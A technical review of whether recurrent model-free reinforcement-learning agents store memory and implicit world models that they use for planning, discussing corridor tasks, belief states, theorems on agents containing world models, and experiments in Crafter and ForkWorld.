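# Whether recurrent model-free reinforcement-learning agents form memory that they use for planning

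## What do "recurrent", "model-free" and "model-based" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent might control a video game character, a robot arm or a simulated animal in a maze. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the designers don't give the agent an explicit model for predicting the results of its actions, and the training procedure doesn't build one. Many model-free agents have *recurrent* neural networks, which carry a set of numbers, called the recurrent state, from one moment to the next. After training on reward alone, those numbers might represent facts about the world, a half-finished plan, or nothing useful.

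The difference matters when circumstances change. An agent that plans can find its way around a newly blocked passage on the first attempt, whereas an agent with only habits has to learn a new one. But researchers use "memory", "model" and "planning" in several senses, and an agent can meet one definition of a term but not another.

### Learning from reward

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, takes an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $r_t$. Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of rewards still to come:

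$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that assigns a probability to each action.

Q-learning reaches a good policy by way of values. For every situation $s$ and action $a$ the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking $a$ and then acting as well as possible. After each step it corrects the estimate a little:

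$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\,]$$

The error in brackets is the reward just received plus the highest value available in the new situation, minus the old estimate; $\alpha$ is a small step size. The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest value. In deep Q-learning, a neural network computes the values, and training uses the same error to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes.

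Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. In the common *actor-critic* version, one output of the network (the actor) gives the action probabilities and another (the critic) gives an estimate $v(s_t)$ of the return. Training moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$(G_t - v(s_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The second factor is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more likely. The first is positive if the return was higher than the critic's estimate and negative if it was lower, so actions that turn out better than expected become more frequent.

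Both formulas count as model-free because neither contains a prediction of the next observation. A model-based method learns (or is given) a function that predicts the next situation and reward from the present situation and a candidate action, and consults it before acting. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) compared the two approaches on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The model-based agent needed less experience to find a good route but used much more computer time per episode (one attempt at the task).

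"Model-free" therefore describes only how the network is trained. The network can learn to compute anything that raises reward, which might include predictions of what actions lead to.

### Feedforward and recurrent agents

A *feedforward* agent computes each action from the current observation alone, so its policy has the form $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$. Once the action is out, nothing of the computation survives. A *recurrent* agent updates a state and acts on that:

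$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step, and its weights are fixed after training, but the recurrent state $h_t$ changes from step to step. Some designs leave out the previous action and reward. An intermediate design gives a network without recurrent state the last few observations together, so the network has no access to anything older.

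Plain recurrent networks are hard to train across long gaps, because the error signal that training sends backwards through time tends to shrink to nothing or blow up on the way. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, gets round this with memory cells whose content persists by default. In simplified form,

$$c_t = \varphi_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t$$

where $c_t$ is the content of the cell and $g_t$ is new material. The forget gate $\varphi_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. With $\varphi_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0$ the cell keeps what it has indefinitely, and the error signal passes back through it undiminished. An output gate controls how much of the content reaches the rest of the network. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a slimmer design with no separate cell, in which one gate settles the balance between old content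 and new.

The most obvious reason to give an agent memory is *partial observability*, which means that the current observation leaves out something the agent needs to act well. If the observation contains everything relevant to the next reward and the next observation, at least one optimal policy needs no memory. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of this well-known fact.

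*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) describes a corridor task that shows why an agent may need memory. The agent starts at one end, where a "road sign" in its first observation shows whether the goal lies north or south. It walks along a corridor in which every cell looks the same, then must turn north or south at a T-junction that looks the same whatever the sign was. Suppose a feedforward agent turns north at the junction with probability $p$. The goal is north half the time, so the agent is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. This holds for any $p$, so training cannot raise its success rate above 50%. A recurrent agent can reach 100% by storing the sign's direction as one bit, copying it at every step and reading it at the junction.

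Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, calculated the exact minimum memory a network needs to reproduce an expert's choices in such a maze. For a two-way sign, the minimum was one bit at every step of the corridor, for every corridor length they checked, up to 80 cells.

A recurrent network has room to store a memory, but learning to use that room is harder, and experiments are needed to show whether training succeeds. Bakker's LSTM agents succeeded in all ten runs at every corridor length up to 50 cells. Another agent had a single memory bit that it could switch on and off, which is exactly what the task requires, but it did worst of the three systems compared. The LSTMs that Ni and colleagues trained on a similar maze began to fail when the sign was 250 steps back, and scored lower than an agent that guessed.

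### Three jobs for recurrent state

The bit in the corridor is a **fact that is no longer visible**. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) calls memory of such a fact declarative memory, a term from psychology, and defines it as knowledge that an agent carries forward within a single episode.

Recurrent state can also store **what the agent has learned about the current task**. Jensen trained a recurrent network on a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that pay out with different probabilities. The probabilities were new in each episode and fixed within it. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs, and its weights did not change during an episode. It still came to favour the better lever over the course of an episode, so the recurrent state must have stored the record of which lever paid. Consistent with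 this, the average state drifted to different regions depending on the payout probabilities. Researchers call this kind of learning meta-reinforcement learning. Slow training of the weights produces a network that learns fast without changing them. Cherepanov and colleagues class such memory as procedural because the agent carries over a skill across many episodes or tasks.

A recurrent state can also carry **unfinished computation** forward. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can never pull them back. The whole board is visible, so the network doesn't need to remember hidden facts. But working out a safe order of pushes may take more calculation than it can do in one time step, and a recurrent state lets it resume where it left off. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that researchers have trained on such puzzles, also updates its state several times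 before each move.

Cherepanov and colleagues' scheme does not include this use, because it treats a task as needing no memory if the current observation contains all the information needed to solve it. That is correct about which facts the task requires. Recurrent state could still help an agent in such a task, though, because the agent may not have enough time to work out what to do.

Only unfinished computation can itself be planning, but it isn't always, since a network might use its extra steps to recognize what is in an image. The other two jobs can supply information that planning needs. To plan a route past a door it saw a minute ago, an agent has to remember where the door was, and to make a plan that involves a lever, it has to have learned what reward the lever gives. But remembering the door and planning the route are separate abilities, so evidence for one is not evidence for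 the other.

### Model-based behaviour and model-based mechanism

The term "model-based" is also ambiguous, because it can describe an agent's behaviour or the mechanism that produces it. Behaviour is model-based if it changes as it would if the agent had worked out the consequences of its actions, and a mechanism is model-based if the agent actually works them out.

Jensen's review contains a case in which the two come apart. An agent can learn a table $M$ that records, for each starting place, how often it will visit every other place if it carries on with its present policy, with later visits discounted. Neuroscientists call this the successor representation. If $r$ lists the reward at each place, the value of every place is simply $M r$. When the rewards change, the agent multiplies the same table by the new list and has new values at once, with no simulated journeys. In Jensen's simulation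 the goal moved after 40 episodes. The agent with the table and an agent that searched through a full model both received the new rewards, and both adapted rapidly. An ordinary model-free learner had no such means of adjusting. (To choose its moves, the agent with the table also looked one step ahead, but no further.)

An observer who saw only that test could not have known whether the agent was using the table or the search. The two led to different behaviour in another simulation, where a large new reward appeared in a corner that the old policy seldom reached. The table gave the corner almost no weight, so the agent kept turning the wrong way. Behaviour can therefore distinguish between mechanisms only when they lead to different actions.

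### What counts as planning

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, define planning by behaviour, and do so deliberately. Textbook definitions, they observe, demand explicit look-ahead with a model. They ask the reader to imagine a deep network that has learned to imitate a planner with near-perfect fidelity, and whether a definition ought to rule it out. They prefer to look for three properties that a planner should have:

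- it copes with new situations drawn from an enormous range of possible layouts;
- it learns from relatively little data;
- it does better when it has extra time to think before acting.

Anyone can measure this without examining the network's internals, but something other than planning might produce all three. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) warns that an agent that behaves like a planner may be following complex learned rules of thumb. The paper therefore defines planning by what happens inside the agent. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition drops the usual requirement of an explicit world model and allows any method of prediction. The paper also sets aside "background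 planning", in which an agent uses a model during training to improve its policy and may then act without looking ahead.

The imaginary imitator can count as planning under one definition but not the other. It meets the behavioural standard if it performs like a planner, but it meets the three-part standard only if its computation still includes candidate actions and their predicted results.

The three-part definition is better for judging whether memory serves planning, because it concerns what the recurrent state holds and what that content does. Its middle condition, that the agent evaluates its plans, is the hardest to test. If a researcher can read an agent's next ten moves out of its recurrent state, those moves might be a plan the agent has weighed against others, or they might be a forecast of its own habits. Bush and colleagues look for signs of evaluation, such as an agent avoiding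 or improving a bad plan, but these are harder to establish than the presence of a plan or its effect on action.

### What counts as a world model

If an agent can plan without an explicit model, it must still get its predictions from somewhere, perhaps from an implicit model in its network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers criteria for when a network contains such a model. A simple function, typically a linear one, must be able to turn the network's internal activity into a simplified description of the state of the world. The paper adds further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could get the same description straight from the network's input. It is *emergent* if no such function could get it from the output. It is *causal* if the description accounts for some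 aspect of what the network does, which researchers can check by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

In the corridor example, the stored bit is causal, because flipping it halfway along makes the agent turn the other way. Whether the bit is learned depends on what counts as the input. It qualifies if the input is only the current observation, which contains no trace of the sign in mid-corridor. If the input is the full history of observations, the bit doesn't qualify, because that history includes the sign from the first step and the network has only kept what it was shown.

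Li, Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge a larger gap: their criteria cover the state of the world but not the effects of actions. A network could meet the criteria by representing a perfect floor plan, yet lack the information to predict where a step to the left would take it. Planning needs those predictions too, so a world model for planning must also contain information about what actions lead to.

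### Why the corridor does not test planning

An agent that scores 100% in the corridor must remember the sign, since no agent without memory can beat 50%, but it may not be planning. It could follow the rule "turn the way the bit points", which doesn't involve considering possible futures or predicting what either turn would bring. An agent that follows this rule does not plan by Bush and colleagues' definition. Another agent that imagined both turns at the junction, predicted the reward for each and chose the better one would also score 100%, so we can't tell from the score whether an agent plans.

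Making the memory task harder does not make it a test of planning. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an endless version of the maze, in which every new corridor brings a new sign and the agent has to overwrite the old one. The right turn still follows from the latest sign by a fixed rule. For planning to matter, the agent must not be able to learn by rote which action each remembered fact calls for. A better test would be a maze whose layout and goal kept changing, with a sign that showed which of many passages was blocked, because the agent would have to work out how the blockage affected its route.

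## Why might training on reward alone put a model of the world into an agent's memory?

Model-free training doesn't specify what the agent should store. In the corridor task, the reward arrives at the junction, long after the sign has gone from view, and doesn't identify the sign as relevant. Training can still teach the agent to remember the sign, because it traces each error back through the recurrent state to the earlier steps that contributed to it. Whether this also produces a model of the world depends on the tasks. Several theorems give conditions under which a competent agent must have learned how its world works, but they differ on where that knowledge has to be. It could be in the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, or in the recurrent state, which changes from step to step.

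### How an error at the junction reaches the sign

The Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN) is an early and fairly simple case. Hausknecht and Stone described it in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015). They modified the Deep Q-Network, which had no recurrent state and played Atari games from the last four screens. DRQN receives one screen at a time and has an LSTM in place of the first fully connected layer, with the same size. Three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, process each screen. The LSTM combines their output with its recurrent state, and a final linear layer turns the LSTM's output into one value per action.

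Training replays stretches of stored experience. At step $T$ it compares the network's value for the action taken with a target:

$$\delta_T = r_T + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(h_{T+1}, a') - Q(h_T, a_T)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the network, which the training program refreshes only now and then so that the target doesn't move with every update. The program treats the target as a constant and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to shrink $\delta_T^2$. But the network computed $h_T$ from $h_{T-1}$, and $h_{T-1}$ from $h_{T-2}$, so the weights also affected the value at step $T$ through what they did at every earlier step $k$. The part of the update that belongs to step $k$ is proportional to

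$$\delta_T \;\frac{\partial Q(h_T,a_T)}{\partial h_T}\;\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}\;\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial \theta}$$

From left to right, the factors are the size of the error, the change in the final state that would raise the value, the effect of each state on the next, and the effect of the weights on the state at step $k$. Adding up the contributions from all steps gives the full update. This procedure is called backpropagation through time.

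A toy network whose state is a single number shows how this happens in the corridor. Let the sign be $x = +1$ for north and $x = -1$ for south. The network sets its state to $wx$ at the sign and multiplies it by $c$ at each of the $n$ steps to the junction, where it values a turn north at $0.5 + u\,c^n w x$. If $w$ starts at zero, this value is 0.5 whichever way the sign pointed. When the sign pointed north and the agent turns north, the reward is 1 and the error is $+0.5$, so the update to $w$ is proportional to $0.5 \times u\,c^n \times (+1)$. When the sign pointed south and the agent turns north, the reward is 0 and the error is $-0.5$, so the update is proportional to $-0.5 \times u\,c^n \times (-1)$. The two updates are equal, so $w$ moves steadily away from zero and the network begins to store the sign.

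Now let $x$ be the colour of the first wall, which is unrelated to the goal. Positive and negative errors follow each colour equally often, so the updates to $w$ cancel on average. In this sense, training reinforces only information that improves later predictions. Other information may still remain in memory, since even an untrained recurrent network retains traces of its past inputs.

Learning is also difficult in the toy model because storing and reading have to develop together, starting from small random weights. If $u$ is zero, the state has no effect at the junction, so no error reaches $w$. If $w$ is zero, the state contains nothing useful for training $u$. The factor $c^n$ also shrinks quickly if $c$ is below 1. For $c = 0.9$, it is about 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50.

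In practice, training also limits how many steps back errors can flow. Hausknecht and Stone tried training on whole episodes, carrying the recurrent state along from the beginning. They also tried starting at random points with the state set to zero and training on a limited number of steps. Both methods worked about equally well on their games, and they chose the random starts, with errors flowing back through ten steps. With that limit, errors can't reach a sign that the agent saw eleven steps earlier. A network that learns to hold information over short gaps might still hold it over longer ones, but training doesn't directly reward it for doing so.

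### What the actor and the critic each reinforce

Policy-gradient training uses the same chain with a different starting point. (It was also earlier: Hausknecht and Stone credit Wierstra and colleagues with training LSTMs this way in 2007.) In a recurrent actor-critic, both outputs read the state $h_T$. The actor's contribution at step $k$ begins with

$$(G_T - v(h_T))\;\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_T \mid h_T)}{\partial h_T}$$

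and continues back through the states exactly as before. In the toy corridor, a correct turn earns more than the critic's estimate of 0.5 and a wrong turn earns less. Either way the update makes the sign's effect on the choice stronger.

The critic adds its own error, $G_T - v(h_T)$, multiplied by the slope of its estimate with respect to the state, and this can reinforce different information from the actor's error. Suppose both goals give the same reward and the actor already turns correctly. The return then depends on how many steps remain, not on where the goal is. Since every cell in the corridor looks alike, the critic's errors favour a count of the steps taken so far, while the actor's errors favour the bit from the sign. If one goal gave a larger reward, the critic would also need that bit in every cell to predict the return. Errors would then arise all along the corridor, and the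 one nearest the sign would have to travel back only one step.

Training favours whatever lowers the error, so it would put a model of the world into an agent's memory only if the model lowered the error, as the bit from the sign does.

### The belief state, and the rule that updates it

There is a standard answer to what an ideal memory would contain. Suppose the true state of the world $s$ is hidden, action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and state $s'$ produces observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s')$. The *belief state* $b_t$ is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done. After each step, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

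$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The belief is a sufficient summary of the history, meaning an agent with the belief can do as well as one with a complete record. If the world's next state depends only on its present state and the action, the past affects future observations and rewards only through the present state. Any course of action therefore has the same expected reward after two histories that lead to the same belief, so the best choice is the same.

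Suppose the corridor has two signs, each correct 80% of the time. If both say north, the probability that the goal lies north is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 94%. If they disagree, it is 50%. A recurrent network could track this with a running tally of north signs minus south signs. The tally differs from episode to episode, so it is kept in the recurrent state. The reliability of the signs is the same in every episode, so the weights that turn the tally into a choice can encode it. Likewise, in the general formula, $b_t$ changes at each step, while $P$ and $O$ are part of the rule for updating it.

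In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) looked for such beliefs in recurrent networks trained by Q-learning. They measured the mutual information between the networks' recurrent states and the correct beliefs, meaning how much one reveals about the other. During training, it rose for the variables that mattered to optimal control and fell for those that didn't. Architectures that reached higher mutual information also earned higher returns.

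The mutual information between the agent's memory and the belief state is good evidence that a model-free objective can produce something like that belief state, at least the part that affects reward. But this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish how the network uses the information. A belief state also describes only the present situation, not what each action would lead to, and a network could update its beliefs well while choosing its actions by fixed rules.

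### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently general agent must have learned the effects of its actions. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and rules that don't change. The agent observes the state fully, acts deterministically, and receives a goal as part of its input. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach this state, take this action there, then end up in that state", or an either-or combination of such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

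The conclusion is that anyone who can query the agent can estimate every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent performs within 10% of the best possible on goals up to depth 101, an observer can use its behavior to estimate a transition probability of 0.3 to within about 0.07.

The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever in a certain room opens a door. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can step left and then press the lever 20 times, with the door opening at most $r$ times, or step right and then press it 20 times, with the door opening more than $r$ times. Its first step reveals which outcome it is betting on. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent steps right when $r$ is 5 and left when $r$ is 6. This switch happens near the middle of the distribution,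 so we can estimate the probability as 6/20, or 0.3. Deeper goals allow more presses and so a finer estimate.

The depth of the agent's goals matters a great deal. Richens and colleagues also proved that no procedure can even partly recover the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the immediate next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, not how much better it is than the others.

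The agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal, because the proof uses only $n$ of them. In experiments on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still worked on agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

But the theorem has little bearing on recurrent memory. The proof uses the agent's first action, before anything has happened in the episode. The recurrent state has no experience to record yet, so the knowledge behind that action must come from the weights. The theorem also assumes full observability, which removes the most obvious reason to have memory. And it covers agents that can pursue a wide range of goals on request, whereas the agents in most studies of recurrence learn from a single reward function. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains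 a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to partially observable environments and to agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. But the proof does not require the agent to remember anything about the episode. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as necessary. An optimal agent needs knowledge of the environment only for its opening bet, and can ignore its observations after that first step.

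Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the theorem would imply that an optimal agent knows the transition probabilities even if every state looked the same. This is because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in that world could be optimal without knowing anything about it. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

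### Recovering a model from Q-values

A Q-learning agent has more than a policy to examine. Its values depend on what actions lead to, so it may be possible to work backwards from them. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, showed when this works. For each goal $g$, the values satisfy

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,[\,r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\,]$$

where $V(s',g)$ is the value of state $s'$ under the agent's policy. Q-learning takes the world as given and solves for $Q$. But if we know the values and the reward function, the only unknowns are the probabilities $P$, and each goal supplies one linear equation.

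One equation is often too few to determine the probabilities. Suppose an action can lead to three places, A, B and C, and for some goal the bracketed quantities are 1, 0.5 and 0. A Q-value of 0.8 is consistent with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but also with 0.8, 0 and 0.2. A second goal, with quantities of 0, 1 and 0.5 and a Q-value of 0.25, provides another equation. Since the probabilities must also sum to 1, only 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fit both Q-values. The same problem can occur without any randomness. In a maze with one goal, two squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so it's impossible to tell from the Q-values which of them a move leads to.

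Letcher and colleagues proved how many goals are enough to recover a model of the environment in different settings. If there are finitely many states and no randomness, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The maze with its equidistant squares is an exception. In random environments, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. With four or more states, some environments can't be recovered from any single reward function, even if we know the values for every policy and discount factor. If the Q-values are slightly wrong, the error in the recovered model is bounded.

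Their extraction method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transition probabilities and computes what the Q-values would be if the guess were right. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the mismatch with the agent's actual values. With the bracketed quantities arranged in a matrix $M$, with a row for each goal and a column for each next state, the update is

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) - \alpha M^{\top}\big(M P(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

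With too few goals P-learning still settles on an answer, but part of that answer is left over from the initial guess.

The method did better in experiments than the theory guarantees. One agent controlled Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and trained on only four goals, all about the fingertip's position. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of about 0.0001. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, and these were close to optimal in the real environment, even for swinging the joints at a given speed, a kind of goal the agent had not trained on. Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

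This result is weaker evidence about what the agent can do with model-free values than about what those values contain. P-learning is a separate program that has access to the reward functions and solves the equations after training has finished. The Reacher agent picks the action with the highest value, which doesn't require solving for $P$. The policies that performed well on new goals were trained inside the extracted model, so their performance doesn't show that the original agent could have reached those goals on its own. The work also doesn't cover partially observable environments. When the state is fully observable, the Q-function maps the current state, an action and a goal to a value, and the information is stored in the weights that define this function.

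### A critic that knows the rules but has no memory

A study of the game Crafter illustrates the difference between weights and state. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to find a diamond. The player earns a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and receives small rewards and penalties when its health changes. The map is new in every episode, and the player sees only part of it. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent to play Crafter with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, and asked whether its critic had learned the rules of the game.

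Researchers edited observations and checked whether the critic's value estimates ranked them as the rules imply. A player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so the critic should value a diamond together with an iron pickaxe above a diamond alone, a pickaxe alone or neither. It did so in 95.61% of 3,483 situations. The equivalent test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, succeeded in 87.67% of cases. The critic also valued a ripe plant, which the player can eat, above an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

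The agent was not recurrent. Naderi and colleagues say it has no memory mechanism and list the lack of information about earlier steps among its limitations. Any information the critic has about pickaxes and diamonds must therefore be in its weights.

Rewards in Crafter run out, so an accurate critic must account for how many achievements the player has already collected. The memoryless agent's critic relied on the inventory, which is part of the observation. When the researchers swapped inventories between early and late moments of the same episode, the late inventory lowered the critic's value estimate at both moments in 89.1% of 10,000 episodes. The agent did not need to remember its progress because the inventory was a fair record of it. An experimenter who added recurrent state and found no improvement might wrongly conclude that the agent had no use for information about the past.

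Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function forms a world model, but their evidence doesn't meet a stricter standard that requires information about what actions lead to. The critic has learned that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together mean reward. A network could learn this combination of features without being able to predict what the screen will look like after any action. The test situations also came from the moment just before the agent collected the diamond, so they don't test whether it plans how to reach a distant one. All the results come from one main training run.

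In 69% of episodes the agent killed itself by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, and in most of these cases the critic's estimate of the return just beforehand was negative. This could be foresight, if the agent anticipated a slow loss of health and chose to avoid it, but actor-critic training would also produce it as a habit. When the critic's estimate is negative, an action that ends the episode with a return of zero does better than the estimate, so training makes that action more frequent. PPO uses the critic to train the actor, not to compare possible futures before acting.

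### What has to be in memory

An agent's recurrent state must contain a piece of knowledge only if that knowledge concerns something that varies between episodes and that the agent can't see. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this case in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Their agent is in one of several domains, which may follow different rules, and it isn't told which. Its memory is a function of its history, and it chooses actions based only on that memory and the goal.

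Suppose that every near-optimal policy is likely to pass through a particular state in each of two domains, and that the good actions there in one domain are all bad in the other. If the agent reached that state with the same memory in both domains, it would act the same way in both and would often be wrong in at least one of them. A near-optimal agent can't be wrong that often, so its memory must differ between the domains.

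The theorem makes this quantitative. Let $\rho$ be the minimum probability of reaching the critical state, $t$ the time of arrival, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ the loss in value from a bad action there, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ the most by which the agent falls short of the optimum. In each domain the agent can choose badly at that state with probability at most

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

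The distributions of memory in the two domains must then differ by at least $1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2$ in total variation, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. If $\eta$ is 0.1 in both domains, the difference is at least 0.8, and an observer who saw only the memory could identify the domain correctly at least 90% of the time.

This generalizes the argument from the corridor. According to the theory of belief states, a belief is enough for optimal behaviour, but the theory doesn't establish whether a successful agent must have anything like one. Yamin and colleagues show that a successful agent must store, in some form, the part of that belief that its choices depend on.

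A further theorem assumes that the memory is good enough to predict the values of a set of special probe goals, each of which tests something about the next state. If two histories produce the same memory, all the probes must then have nearly the same values after both, so actions must have nearly the same results. A decoder can therefore approximately predict the next state from the memory and a proposed action. This result depends heavily on the assumption, because a memory that can predict the values of all the probes already contains the next-state predictions in another form. The theorem doesn't show that training on ordinary goals would produce such a memory.

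### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues tested both theorems in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent sees its position and which end it should reach. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one. A Q-learner without memory that always takes the same action in the same place can succeed in at most half the cases. They trained six kinds of agent, with eight runs of each. Among these, the stacked agent received its last three steps, including its actions, and the oracles were told whether the actions were swapped.

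| Agent | Success rate | Domain readable on later visits to the fork | Decoder's error at the fork | Error of a guess without the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Stacked steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent (DRQN), positions only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent (DRQN), positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Oracle, memoryless | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.50 |
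| Oracle, recurrent | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The third column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that read the domain from the network's activity. On the first visit to the fork, the probe's accuracy was at chance for every agent tested, because nothing in the corridor reveals the domain. After the agent had entered an arm and come back, the probe was almost always right for the agents with access to the past. This agrees well with the first theorem. The recurrent state had recorded something the agent discovered during the episode, which the fixed weights could not have done.

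The success rates are harder to interpret. The memoryless agent scored far below the 50% it could have reached by committing to one arm. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory updates at the fork, which kept the agent there until time ran out. The theorem implies only that such an agent can't be near-optimal. The recurrent agents did no better than the stacked agent because the evidence they needed was only a few steps old. The recurrent oracle, which was given the answer from the start, also scored only 0.78. So failure to work out the domain can't fully explain why the recurrent agents fell short of a perfect score. The gap may reflect the difficulty of training recurrent networks.

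The last two columns concern the second theorem. The researchers trained a separate network, the decoder, to predict the next position from the agent's internal activity and action. For the recurrent agent that received only positions, the decoder's error at the fork was 0.17, compared with 0.46 for always guessing the most common outcome. The agent's memory may therefore have contained a model of how the world responds to its actions, but this result alone does not establish that.

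The result for the memoryless oracle suggests a more modest reading. The agent's only information about the current domain was the label it was given, yet the decoder's error was zero. The decoder had learned from its own training data what each action does in each domain, so it needed only the label and the position to select the right rule. The recurrent agents' memory could likewise have held a single bit, "swapped" or "not swapped", which is enough to choose between two models but doesn't contain either of them. As in the corridor, an agent could act on that bit by a fixed rule, without planning.

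A harder version would have many possible sets of rules, in combinations that were not used to train either the agent or the decoder. The recurrent state would then have to contain the details of how the current world works, because a label would not be enough.

### Does training on reward favour thinking?

None of these theorems shows that an agent will use what it knows to plan. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) addresses that use by adding thought states and thought actions to the standard description of an environment. A thought action changes only the agent's thought state. It earns no reward but takes up a time step, so discounting makes all later rewards worth slightly less.

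Their first result is that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, which seems to rule thinking out. Thinking for $k$ steps before acting multiplies the agent's return by $\gamma^k$, so a policy that takes the same action at once does better.

Thinking can still appear during training, before the policy becomes optimal. Hanna and Corrado describe a row of ten cells with a goal at one end and an agent with two thought states. The initial policy moves the agent away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of policy improvement, the agent has learned to switch to the better thought state and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly when it is near the goal and thinks first when it is far away. After ten, it no longer thinks. They prove that policy improvement selects a thought action only if the policy already does better in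 the thought state that follows. Whether thinking emerges therefore depends on the initial policy, because thinking gives the agent access to competence it has but isn't using. They take this to explain why reinforcement learning brings out reasoning in language models, which start with much competence from earlier training.

Hanna and Corrado's result applies less directly to the recurrent agents considered here. It concerns thinking as an action that the agent chooses in place of a move, which they distinguish from computation inside the network. A DRC network updates its state several times before each move, whether or not this helps, and loses no reward by doing so. The proof also assumes that the policy can store the best action for every state. This is true of a lookup table, but a network of limited size facing an enormous number of puzzles may be able to produce the right move only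 by working it out.

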